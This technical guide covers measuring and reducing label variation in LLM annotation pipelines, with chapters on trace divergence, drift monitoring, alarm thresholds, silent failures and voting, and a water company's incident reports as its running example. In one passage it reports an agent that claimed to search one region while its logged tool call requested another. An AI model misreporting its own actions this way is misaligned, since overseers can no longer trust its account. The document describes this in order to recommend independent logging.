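Suppose step 4 runs a hundred times on the saved list from run A and a hundred times on the saved list from run B. With run A's list, it chooses "software fault" 90 times and "operator error" 10 times. With run B's list, it chooses "software fault" 20 times. Changing the list therefore shifts the probability of "software fault" by 70 percentage points. But step 4 also varies when the list stays the same. Two repeats give different answers 18 per cent of the time with run A's list and 32 per cent with run B's.

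To compare the two sources, the company also needs to know how often each list occurs. Suppose that step 2 classifies the controller as equipment in 80 per cent of runs and as a person in 20 per cent, and that this choice always determines the merge. The overall probability of "software fault" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so two complete runs differ 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 = 36.5 per cent of the time. With the list held fixed, they would differ 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 32 = 20.8 per cent of the time on average. Variation in step 4 therefore accounts for 57 per cent of the flip rate, and the change in the list for the other 43 per cent.

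Among pairs of complete runs that end in different categories, 65 per cent first diverge at step 2. Counting first divergences assigns all of these pairs to step 2, even those that would have diverged at step 4 anyway, so it can overstate the importance of early steps. The count is useful for deciding where to look, but repeating a step with its input fixed gives a better estimate of how much a repair would help. If the company made step 2 always classify the controller as equipment, the flip rate for this report would fall from 36.5 to 18 per cent.

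The fixed inputs should come from several runs, because a single saved list may be unusually easy. If the step uses search results or other outside data, the company has to save and reuse those too. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) calls this "mock replay", in which the agent reasons again but receives the tool outputs recorded in the original run. The paper proposes it for testing a new model or prompt on old cases, which measures configuration variation. If the model and prompt stay the same, it measures run-to-run variation.

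### How differences spread

The chance that two runs differ grows with each step in a pipeline. Suppose the extraction, merging and categorising steps each repeat their output 95 per cent of the time when given the same input. If the steps vary independently, all three repeat their output about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With ten such steps, the figure would be about 60 per cent.

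Changes at different steps probably tend to affect the same ambiguous reports. All three steps would repeat 95 per cent of the time if the changes always occurred together and 85 per cent if no two ever did, so assuming independence gives close to the lowest possible figure.

The final category can also be more stable than the steps before it, because later steps can remove a difference. Once the merging step has joined "P-4" and "pump 4", the remaining steps get identical inputs. In other pipelines the differences grow, as in the Babylon crawls, where each list of facts determined the next questions.

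Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, measure this spread between two traces by cascade depth, the number of consecutive steps after the first divergence that match nothing in the rest of the other trace. In the pump 4 example the depth is 2, because steps 3 and 4 both differ.

Their May 2026 study compares original questions with altered versions, so it tests changed inputs rather than repeated runs on the same input. Ten models answered mathematics questions and questions that require several documents. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than changes in layout, changes in order, or added irrelevant sentences. But this gap may depend on the model that judged the answers. When a second model rejudged a sample of the answers, paraphrases and synonyms had the larger effect in only 20 of 36 combinations of model and task.

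For an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, Zhang and Guo analysed 1,800 runs in detail. The first action usually stayed the same after a paraphrase, but the written reasoning drifted from the original starting at the second step. A check that compares only the first actions would miss this drift. The cascade was only 0.17 steps deeper for paraphrases and synonyms than for the other changes. This difference also varied by task among the original ten models. It was 0.38 steps on school arithmetic, but there was no clear difference on harder mathematics or on questions that require several documents.

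Researchers can also study the spread by deliberately disturbing one step. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single model call or message by one second in two systems that write software, using 30 tasks with five runs per condition. In a simple system with two agents, delaying a model call added an average of 1.05 seconds to the whole run, and delaying a message added 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system, delaying a model call added an average of 48 seconds (median 14), and delaying a message added 59 seconds (median 7).

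They interpret the ChatDev results as a small delay spreading through many later steps. But a pause doesn't change the text the agents read, so much of the extra time may be ordinary variation between runs. Comparing the undisturbed runs with each other would show how large that variation is. A more relevant test for an annotation pipeline would change the content of a step, for example by replacing one entity type, and check whether the final labels differ more than they do between undisturbed runs.

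### 8,092 differing answers at Adobe

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, published in November 2026, Gupta, Bhatia and Li counted first divergences between runs of a working system at Adobe. The system answers questions about the company's products by searching the documentation and writing an answer from what it finds. A language model decides what to search for, how many searches to send at once and when to stop.

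They ran each of 739 questions ten times, keeping the model, tools, documents and settings fixed. With 45 pairs of runs per question, that makes 33,255 pairs in total. A judge model set aside the pairs whose answers were equivalent, which left 8,092, or about 24 per cent. For each of these, Gupta and colleagues aligned the two traces and recorded the first difference:

| First difference between the two runs | Pairs | Share |
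|---|---|---|
| Tools or document collections | 476 | 5.9% |
| **Searches, in total** | **3,555** | **43.9%** |
| Searches: number sent in parallel in the first round | 1,623 | 20.1% |
| Searches: small wording differences across the whole run | 823 | 10.2% |
| Searches: other differences | 1,109 | 13.7% |
| Written reasoning | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| One run takes more steps | 990 | 12.2% |
| Final answer only | 1,454 | 18.0% |
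| Other | 243 | 3.0% |

For one question about reporting features, one run began with four parallel searches and another with three. Differences in searching also affected whether the system found the right documentation page. It found the page in all ten runs for 50.9 per cent of the questions and in at least one run for 69.4 per cent, so for nearly a fifth of the questions some runs found the page and others didn't. A simpler version that always ran a single search found the page for 61.8 per cent of the questions, about the same as the full system's average of 61.5 per cent.

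When only the final answer differed, one answer was usually more complete than the other, but 185 of the 1,454 pairs contradicted each other. In response to a question about what a development sandbox is, one run produced the claim that production sandboxes cannot be reset, and another produced the claim that they can be reset with caution.

The shares depend on similarity thresholds. Gupta and colleagues scored the similarity of searches and reasoning from 0 to 1, based on shared words. When two runs sent the same number of searches, the researchers paired the most similar ones and counted a divergence if the worst-matched pair scored below 0.40. For written reasoning, the threshold was 0.45. If two runs showed no divergence at any single step but their searches as a whole scored between 0.40 and 0.85, the researchers classified the difference as a search difference with small changes in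 wording. If the searches as a whole scored above 0.85, they attributed the difference to the final answer.

Moving the 823 pairs with small wording differences into the "final answer only" row would cut the share for searches from 43.9 to 33.8 per cent and raise the share for final answers from 18.0 to 28.1 per cent. Gupta and colleagues did not test other thresholds and describe the proportions as specific to the ones they chose. The number of parallel searches is easier to compare because it is an exact count, but its share still depends partly on how many pairs the earlier test of written reasoning had already classified.

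The study also can't show how often a difference in searching was harmless, because Gupta and colleagues looked for the first divergence only in pairs of runs with different answers. If the number of searches differed just as often between runs with equivalent answers, it would explain little about why answers differ. They suggest letting the question alone determine such planning decisions, so that the same question always leads to the same decision, but they have not tested whether this makes the answers more consistent. Counting only first divergences also tends to favour early steps, so the 18 per cent for final answers probably understates how much the answering step varies by itself.

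These percentages shouldn't be applied to annotation, because about 45 per cent of the differing pairs first diverged over the choice of tools, the number of searches or the number of steps, and the water company's pipeline fixes all three in advance. Its extraction and categorising steps would probably account for larger shares of the first divergences.

### Comparing runs that take different routes

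Runs of a fixed pipeline are easy to align because they all have the same steps. Agents choose their own steps, so one run may search the web for a price while another writes a program to fetch it. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that aligns such runs at "information nodes", the points where a run has obtained a particular piece of information by any method.

The tool is for systems in which one agent directs the others. It splits the directing agent's messages into parts wherever the meaning changes sharply from one message to the next, as measured by embeddings. A language model then summarises each part and proposes nodes, which the developer can edit, merge or reject. A flow diagram shows how many runs passed from each node to the next, how many failed, and how many recovered after failing. From there, the developer can open the individual actions and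 the original logs.

In a case study, a developer who had helped with the design compared five runs in which Microsoft's Magentic-One system tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. None finished the task. In some runs, the system kept trying to read prices from websites until a CAPTCHA blocked it. In others, it got further by writing a program to fetch the data. The developer suggested having the system detect repeated failed visits and change its approach sooner.

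Yan and colleagues then had five other people with experience of agent systems work through the same case in sessions of about 70 minutes. On a seven-point scale, their average ratings were 2.8 for mental demand, 2.6 for effort and 2.2 for frustration. One participant had previously spent hours comparing logs line by line. But nobody did the task with ordinary logs for comparison, and the study doesn't report how accurately the participants identified causes. The ratings suggest that the tool is comfortable to use, but we can't tell from this study whether it is faster or more accurate than the alternatives.

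The alignment can introduce errors because a language model decides whether each run reached each node, and a wrong decision can look like a difference between runs. Yan and colleagues suggest repeating these decisions and taking a vote. They also say the method works poorly when runs share few milestones.

Vispute and Kadam, also writing in March 2026, argue that ordinary traces lack a common structure for comparing how agents reason across many runs. A trace may contain an agent's reasons, but only as free text, so it is hard to count in how many of thousands of runs the agent changed its plan after the first step. They propose a fixed record with separate fields for why the agent took a step, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. They acknowledge that custom spans and fields can approximate this, but say every team would build them differently.

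Custom fields can solve much of this problem within one project. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues adds stable names for each phase, step, message and model call to ordinary OpenTelemetry traces, and they used it with both of their test systems. A common standard would still help people who compare traces from different organisations. The water company controls its whole pipeline, so it only has to choose its field names once and keep them.

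An annotation pipeline also has less need for the agent's stated reasons, which may be wrong. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching in the Montreal region when it had requested Ashburn. They therefore recommend logging tool calls independently of the agent and checking its account against that log.

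## How can a pipeline in use be monitored for changes in its labels?

A pipeline in regular use normally processes each text once. The water company gets one category per incident report and can't see whether a second run, or last month's model, would have given a different one. A changed label looks like any other entry in the table, so to find one, the company has to repeat some of the work or compare its results with an earlier period. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, divides monitoring into six stages, the first of which includes choosing a baseline. The baseline can be a reference data set, a period that someone has validated, or another standard of comparison.

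### Three ways to detect a change

| Method | Extra work | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run a fixed reference set on a schedule | The whole set each time | A change in the model, server or configuration | Problems with new kinds of text |
| Run a random sample of live texts twice | One extra run per sampled text | Labels becoming less stable on current texts | A changed label that both runs share |
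| Watch category shares, parsing failures and label probabilities | Almost none | Sudden shifts across all texts | Changes that cancel out, and the cause of a shift |

A reference set is a fixed collection of texts with stored labels. Camuffo and colleagues, who call it an audit set, recommend 100 texts by default. The set should include clear examples of every category as well as boundary texts, which are sensitive to changes in the model. Two people label each text and settle their disagreements, so the set can also be used to measure accuracy. Correcting a label or editing a text would spoil the comparison with earlier runs, so any revision needs a new version.

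For tasks with few categories, Camuffo and colleagues consider 30 to 50 texts enough to detect a change of more than 0.05 in kappa. That seems optimistic, because with two equally common categories, changing the label of one text out of 50 moves kappa by 0.04.

The random sample shows how stable the labels are on incoming texts. If the company receives 1,000 reports a day and runs 20 of them twice, it collects about 600 pairs of labels a month. But if an updated model always outputs "operator error" where the old one always output "software fault", both new runs agree and the flip rate stays at zero. Re-running some of last month's reports and comparing the new labels with the originals would reveal the change.

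Each category's share of the labels can be calculated from the pipeline's ordinary output. *LLM-as-classifier* (2025) describes a statistically significant change in these shares as the most direct signal of drift. With 1,000 reports a week, a category share of 30 per cent varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so a change of 5 points is worth investigating. A rise in parsing failures can reveal a change in the model's output format even when its judgements stay the same.

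Label probabilities can change before any label does. For example, the probability of a report's top category may fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while the category stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected changes as small as a single step of extra training, using token probabilities from requests with one input token and one output token. Only some services return these probabilities. The values also vary slightly between identical requests, so the monitor has to compare them statistically instead of looking for exact matches.

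### Setting the alarm for a reference set

Suppose the reference set has 500 reports, and in normal conditions 3 per cent of the labels in each re-run depart from the stored ones. The company should expect 500 × 0.03 = 15 departures. If every report has the same independent chance of departing, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 3.8$$

Three standard deviations above 15 is 26.4, so the alarm goes off at more than 26 departures. When nothing is wrong, about 0.3 per cent of re-runs set it off, or roughly one a year if the company re-runs the set daily. If the departure rate doubles to 6 per cent, about three re-runs in four will set it off. With only 100 reports, the same rule would set off the alarm at more than 8 departures, and a re-run would catch a doubling only about one time in seven.

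The assumption of equal chances is usually wrong, because the same few boundary texts cause most of the label changes. Suppose 30 of the 500 reports each have a 50% chance of changing label and the other 470 never change. The company still expects 15 departures, but the standard deviation is now √(30 × 0.25), or 2.7, so the alarm should go off above 23 departures.

Storing labels from a single run causes another problem. Suppose 150 reports each get their most common category in 90 per cent of runs, and the labels of all other reports never change. If the stored labels are the most common categories, a re-run differs from them on 15 reports on average. If the stored labels come from one earlier run, about 15 of them are already unusual, and the average rises to 27. The alarm would then go off about half the time even with nothing wrong.

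Basing the baseline on repeated runs avoids both problems. The company could run the set 20 times over several days and store each report's most common label. It could then run the set another 20 times, count how many labels differ from the stored ones in each run, and set the alarm from the average and spread of those counts. This also accounts for conditions that affect many reports at once, such as server load, which the formula leaves out.

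An unusually low count can also indicate a change. If an updated model always gives the stored label for each of the 30 coin-flip items, the departures drop from about 15 to zero. In that example, the company should investigate counts below 7 as well as above 23.

Checking more often can also raise the number of false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied language models that score the answers of another AI product. When Li applied a common test with a 5 per cent error rate after every new observation, it gave a false alarm in 75 per cent of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative is a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor after each new observation. If nothing has changed, the factor averages at most 1, and the score has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however often anyone checks it. This method gave false alarms in 3 per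 cent of the same unchanged streams.

Boundary texts make a departure count noisy, but they become useful for detecting changes if the company runs each one several times. If the model hasn't changed, a report that used to split evenly between two categories would get the same label in all ten runs only about once in 500 tests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this principle in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They sent very short prompts to hosted models at temperature zero, kept up to five prompts per model that produced more than one answer, and sampled each 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. They then took three new samples of each prompt every day.

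A 23-day study detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 model services. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The services were mostly inexpensive ones reached through the marketplace OpenRouter, so the rate may differ elsewhere. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year. The method detects almost any change in a model but can't show whether the change matters for incident reports, so a detected change is a good trigger for an extra run of the reference set.

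### Did the texts change, or the model?

Suppose the share of reports labelled "equipment failure" rises from 30 to 38 per cent in January. Frost may have burst more pipes, or the model may have started to apply the category more broadly. The reference set contains the same reports in January as in December, so frost can't affect their labels.

| Category shares in live reports | Reference set | Likely explanation |
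|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Normal | The reports changed |
| Normal | Too many departures | The model or configuration changed, and its effects on the totals cancelled out |
| Shifted | Too many departures | The model or configuration changed, and perhaps the reports too |

To find the cause in the last case, the company can run December's reports through January's pipeline. If the share labelled "equipment failure" also rises to 38 per cent for those reports, the change in the pipeline explains the shift.

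Li tested this separation with 200 human-labelled items. After every five new answers from the product, the judge model rescored one of these items. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With only 50 items, and one rescored after every twenty answers, it detected the change in 4 of the 60 streams of each kind.

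A small, slow reference set can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In another test, Li made the judge artificially harsher. The smaller set showed the change so late that the method wrongly attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 streams of chatbot answers. With the larger, faster set, the method made this mistake in none of the 60. If the water company re-runs its reference set only once a quarter, the set will be little help in explaining a shift that appeared this week.

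A reference set also goes out of date. If the company starts using inspection drones, a set from the previous year contains no drone incidents, so the pipeline could mislabel all of them while its results on the set still look normal. *LLM-as-classifier* suggests periodically letting the model propose topics for recent texts without a fixed list, to see whether new subjects have appeared. People then need to label some of the new texts for the next version of the set.

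### Failures that set off no alarm

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs with language models. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures during which every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output discovered about 70 per cent of them, and the system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none.

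The figure for tests follows partly from the definition of a silent failure, which excludes any failure that a test caught at once. Wu also built and ran the system, and acknowledges that an unusually attentive operator may have raised the share of failures that a person found. The study is better evidence of how such failures happen than of how common they are.

In one incident, a parser identified each field by its line number, and the model sometimes left out a line. Every later field then moved up one place, and users received messages with a row of separator characters as the title. The same error could easily occur in an annotation pipeline, where it could put a severity score in the injury column of the water company's table. Wu's remedy was to have parsers find fields by name.

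Monitoring can also fail silently. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and reporting success. Wu discovered them after deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught and seeing the check still pass. The water company can test its own alarm by changing 30 labels in a copy of a normal re-run and confirming that the alarm goes off.

Records can also disappear without an error message. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to extract and classify organisations' responses to AI incidents from 9,705 news articles. The model found responses in 6,902 articles, but the final table contained only 6,893 because the program didn't save the model's output for the other nine, which had an inconsistent format.

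Nine records are too few to affect the study's conclusions, but all of them came from one of its three databases. Popchanovska and colleagues report the number of records at every stage, so readers can see the loss. A pipeline can check for such losses automatically by confirming that the number of texts entering a step equals the number leaving it plus the number rejected, and by recording a reason for each rejection.

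*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53 per cent of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent, meaning they surfaced only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Public incidents aren't a random sample of failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often pipelines fail silently. The paper also treats unannounced updates by a provider and changes in the incoming data as separate kinds of drift, which need different repairs.

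### Can a language model find the fault in a trace?

In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (August 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether language models can diagnose faults from traces. They deliberately disrupted five systems of cooperating agents with ten kinds of fault, including failed tools, long delays, requests sent to the wrong agent and corrupted tool outputs. They collected 250 traces with a fault and 25 without. The models had to name the fault and the component responsible.

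The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right kind of fault first in 24.8 per cent of the faulty traces, compared with about 9 per cent for random guessing. It identified the right component 31 per cent of the time, and both the component and the kind of fault 22 per cent of the time. Explicit errors were much easier to identify. Every model listed a failed tool among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases, but no model listed corrupted outputs among its top three in more than 5 of 25.

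None of the ten faults is category drift. Corrupted output is the closest, because the trace can look normal while its content is wrong. Zhang and colleagues altered a tool's output in a single execution, whereas drift comes from the model itself and may change only a few labels in a hundred. Detecting drift requires comparing many reports with a baseline, because a single report labelled "operator error" shows no sign of it.

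A fault-free trace of the same input helped models diagnose faults that change something measurable. When an oversized response had filled one model's context, the trace raised the share of cases with the right answer in the top three by 55 percentage points. For corrupted outputs, it made results 5 to 15 points worse. The diagnoses also varied between runs. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek again, 48 per cent of its first guesses changed, although its overall accuracy moved by less than a point. For category drift, counting departures with ordinary code is simpler and more dependable. If the count shows drift, people can compare traces from before and after to find the first step that differs.

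### What to log and publish

Other people can check the labels only if the records survive. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a review of 85 papers from 2024. Eighteen of them used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of these were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. The guidelines, last revised in June 2026, separate requirements from recommendations:

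| | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, chosen settings, dates of the study | Default settings, system fingerprints |
| Prompts and pipeline | All prompts, the role of each component, how data moves between them | How the prompts developed, source code |
| Outputs | Removal of sensitive information before publication | Full logs of prompts and responses, traces of tool calls |
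| Variation | A discussion of limitations | Repeated runs, the spread of results, a reason for the number of runs |

A company that can't publish confidential material, such as its prompts, can provide summaries and representative examples instead. Baltes and colleagues prefer open trace formats, such as OpenTelemetry's, to formats that only one tool can read.

Keeping these records takes little effort if the program writes them as it runs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) comes with a notebook that automatically logs each prompt, request identifier, model name, setting and output. The guide also recommends recording the time of every call so that users can match a change in the labels to a provider's update.

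There is a good case for requiring annotation projects to publish their raw outputs. Nobody can generate them again after a provider retires the model, but anyone who has them can try another parser or count the failures. A team monitoring a live pipeline should also publish the version of its reference set, the departure counts from its baseline runs, the alarm limits and the date of every alarm, so that readers can see which labels came before a change and which came after.

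## What reduces the variation, and what does it cost?

A deterministic server returns the same label every time it receives the same request, but a report like the one about pump 4 is still just as close to the boundary between two categories, so a reworded prompt or an updated model could change its label. Other remedies combine several outputs into one label or change the task so that fewer texts fall near a boundary.

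### Voting over repeated runs

The simplest way to combine outputs is to label each text several times and keep the most common label. Suppose only two categories are plausible, and the model chooses the main one with probability $p$. The main category wins a vote of five runs if it comes up at least three times:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Probability of the main category | Two single runs differ | Main category wins a vote of five | Two votes of five differ |
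|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 89.6% | 18.6% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 68.3% | 43.3% |
| 0.51 | 50% | 51.9% | 49.9% |

A majority vote over a few runs almost eliminates the variation for a text that gets its main category in 90 per cent of runs, but hardly changes it for a text that gets it in 60 per cent. Texts near the boundary cause most of the label changes, and adding runs helps them only slowly. It takes about 65 runs for the main category to win the vote 95 per cent of the time if it appears in 60 per cent of runs, and about 6,800 if it appears in 51 per cent.

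The benefit of voting therefore depends on how the instability is spread across the texts. In the earlier example of two collections with the same 5 per cent flip rate, a vote over five runs leaves the rate unchanged in the collection where a tenth of the texts are equally likely to get either label, but cuts it to about 0.03 per cent in the collection where every text is equally unstable. In both cases, the vote costs five times as much as a single run.

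*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that, with enough runs, a vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. When the label is a single token, one run at temperature zero gives that same answer, apart from small arithmetic differences, so there is little reason to pay for a vote.

Voting is easier to justify when the model reasons first, because a run at temperature zero follows only one of many possible reasoning paths, and that path may not lead to the most common label. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the majority vote of three sampled runs was more accurate than an average single run. For the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, it was more accurate than the best of the three runs. Turning sampling off made the ratings repeatable but less accurate.

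### Voting over prompts

Repeating one prompt can't remove the effect of its wording. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational. Liu ran every prompt on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero to classify 500 questions by the type of answer they called for: a number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation.

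GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 80.8 per cent depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39.2 to 75.6 per cent. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer expected, and worst when asked what kind of answer someone who asked the question would be expecting. A researcher would have no obvious reason to expect accuracy to differ by 26 percentage points between these two prompts.

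GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts for 71 per cent of the questions on average. When Liu took a majority vote over five prompts, agreement between votes rose to nearly 90 per cent. With ten prompts it reached 95 per cent, at ten times the cost of a single prompt. Average accuracy also rose by about 9 per cent. The spread in agreement shrank most in going from one prompt to three, so even a small set of paraphrases is useful.

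The 95 per cent agreement may overstate how well two independent projects would agree. All the votes drew on the same 20 prompts, and two random groups of ten from a pool of 20 share five prompts on average. If Liu's groups overlapped like this, part of the agreement came from the shared prompts. Liu also wrote all 20 prompts alone, and prompts by different researchers would probably vary more.

Liu's second task was to rate the truth of 1,200 political statements on a six-point scale. The prompts produced nearly equal average scores, and Liu concludes that labels are more stable when a task depends on factual knowledge. But pairs of prompts gave the same rating for only 46 to 71 per cent of statements, so individual labels were no more stable than in the question task. About 30 per cent of the ratings were exactly right. Liu acknowledges that voting can make errors like these more consistent.

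### Voting over models

A vote over several models can also cancel out any one model's quirks. In the replication of 14 political science studies, Nakamura and colleagues compared majority votes with individual annotators. The models' majority vote had an alpha with individual people that was on average 0.07 higher than a typical single model's. Taking a majority vote of the three people raised their agreement with the models by 0.08. Nakamura and colleagues caution that higher agreement need not mean higher accuracy, because a majority can overrule a reasonable minority reading.

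The gain is over the average model, and a project that already knows its best model may gain nothing. De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, had eleven models label 1,000 texts from each of four standard data sets. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the categories:

| Task | Best single model | Vote of eleven |
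|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.913 | 0.874 |
| Types of encyclopedia entry | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| Purpose of a scientific citation | 0.819 | 0.791 |

The vote never beat the best model, although the paper's highlights describe it as often matching or beating the top models. The vote's advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which model is best. On news topics, agreement with the majority was a poor guide to quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy but ranked tenth of eleven in agreement with the vote, so a project that excluded apparent outliers would have lost its most accurate model.

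*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used six models to label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election for five kinds of harmful content, such as conspiracy and hate speech. Crowd workers labelled 1,000 of the posts for comparison. Votes of three models generally agreed with the crowd's majority better than single models did, especially when the three came from different companies. For conspiracy, the average kappa was 0.62 for these votes and about 0.60 for single models. For hate speech, it was 0.43 for the votes and 0.38 for single models, although GPT-4o alone reached 0.46. Votes of five models did slightly worse overall than votes of three.

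Money is rarely the obstacle at this scale. According to Wang and colleagues, annotating 1,000 posts would cost about $0.31 with the three smaller models together, about $11.37 with the three larger ones, and about $130 with one crowd worker.

### Why extra voters add so little

Voting improves accuracy when the voters make different mistakes. Three models that are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 89.6 per cent of the time. If they give the same wrong answers to the same texts, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time.

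Real models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes shared biases to overlapping training data and describes full independence as unattainable.

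If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, the number of independent votes that $N$ voters are worth is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Adding attempts can't raise that number above $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, which is 3.3 in this case. With a correlation of 0.5, going from three attempts to five adds only 0.17 of an independent vote, which could explain why adding more votes didn't help with the election posts.

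Choosing dissimilar models reduces errors slightly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, they still gave 9.0 per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups. In *Model Capability Dominates*, giving copies of one model different reasoning strategies did not improve results on competition mathematics. Varying the prompt can therefore make labels less dependent on one wording without making them more accurate.

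### Clearer categories

Redefining a category can move a text away from the boundary, which voting can't do. If the codebook defines a frozen controller as a software fault even when an operator made things worse, the probability of that label for the pump 4 report might rise from 0.51 to 0.9.

People labelled whether texts about international crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their agreement with one another was low, with an alpha of only about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the same people labelled the same texts again, their alpha was 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the people's labels.

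The people had written the new rules and seen the texts before, which probably inflated their improvement. The models had neither advantage, so their gains are better evidence. Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to the old or the new codebook, and those given the new one also did better. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with it, perhaps because small models follow longer instructions less well.

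Classification rules seem to help more than definitions alone. Nakamura and colleagues also tested all 64 combinations of six optional prompt parts on seven open models. Rules raised agreement with people by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for a definition of the topic. On the citation task, however, replacing bare category names with descriptions raised agreement (alpha) among de-Marcos and colleagues' eleven models from 0.568 to 0.681.

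Changing the model or prompt doesn't remove all ambiguity. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated errors caused by ambiguous tasks from errors specific to a model, on four annotation tasks from education. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 reduced the model-specific errors but changed the share due to ambiguity by less than 1 percentage point on each task. Better prompts and voting over five outputs also barely changed that share.

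This stability comes partly from the formula. If people make errors on a share $h$ of texts and the model on a share $m$, Xu and colleagues attribute $hm/(h+m)$ to ambiguity and the rest of the model's errors to the model itself. Suppose people make errors on 20 per cent of texts, and a better model lowers the error rate from 30 to 20 per cent. The share attributed to ambiguity then falls only from 12 to 10 per cent, while the share attributed to the model falls from 18 to 10 per cent, whatever the true cause of the improvement. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although it fits the arithmetic of voting.

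An explicit "none fits" option handles reports that belong in no category. Without one, a report about a stolen van has to go into one of the water company's categories, and the model may find several of them equally poor. The option should be separate from "not enough information", which applies when a report could belong to a category but leaves out the deciding fact. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while lowering validity. However, the new option adds another boundary where labels can flip, and a model may overuse it, so its effect on the flip rate needs testing.

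Splitting a hard judgment into simpler ones works similarly. The company could ask whether a machine failed, whether an operator broke a procedure and whether maintenance was overdue, then use a fixed rule to turn the answers into a category. This helps if each question has a clearer answer than the original one, much as splitting news reports into atomic facts made the ATOM system's extraction steadier. If "broke a procedure" is vague, the near tie moves to that question. Each extra question also adds cost and another chance for the answers to vary.

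### Do fixed formats help or harm?

A short answer in a fixed format leaves fewer tokens at which two runs can diverge and less for a parser to misread. Most services can enforce a format through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break it. The effect on accuracy depends on the model and on how complicated the format is:

- **Little change:** *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three hosted models on facts from 115 audio sources. Enforcing the format changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.
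- **A large loss for one model:** In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcement cost Qwen3-8B 1.2 points of accuracy, gpt-oss-20b a noisy 4.4, and Llama 3.1 8B 25.3. Merely asking for the same format in the prompt had a much smaller effect.
- **A small gain after free reasoning:** *Constrained Decoding* (2026) let six Qwen models reason in ordinary language and constrained only the final answer. Accuracy on a letter puzzle rose by 1.1 to 2.7 points.
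- **Losses on complex forms:** *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic work for simple forms but can lower accuracy on large, deeply nested ones.

The water company's last step outputs one category from a list of six. This is a very simple format, so enforcing it is probably safe. If the task needs reasoning, the model should have room for it before the constrained answer. Adding reasoning just for consistency isn't worthwhile, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved neither reliability nor agreement with people.

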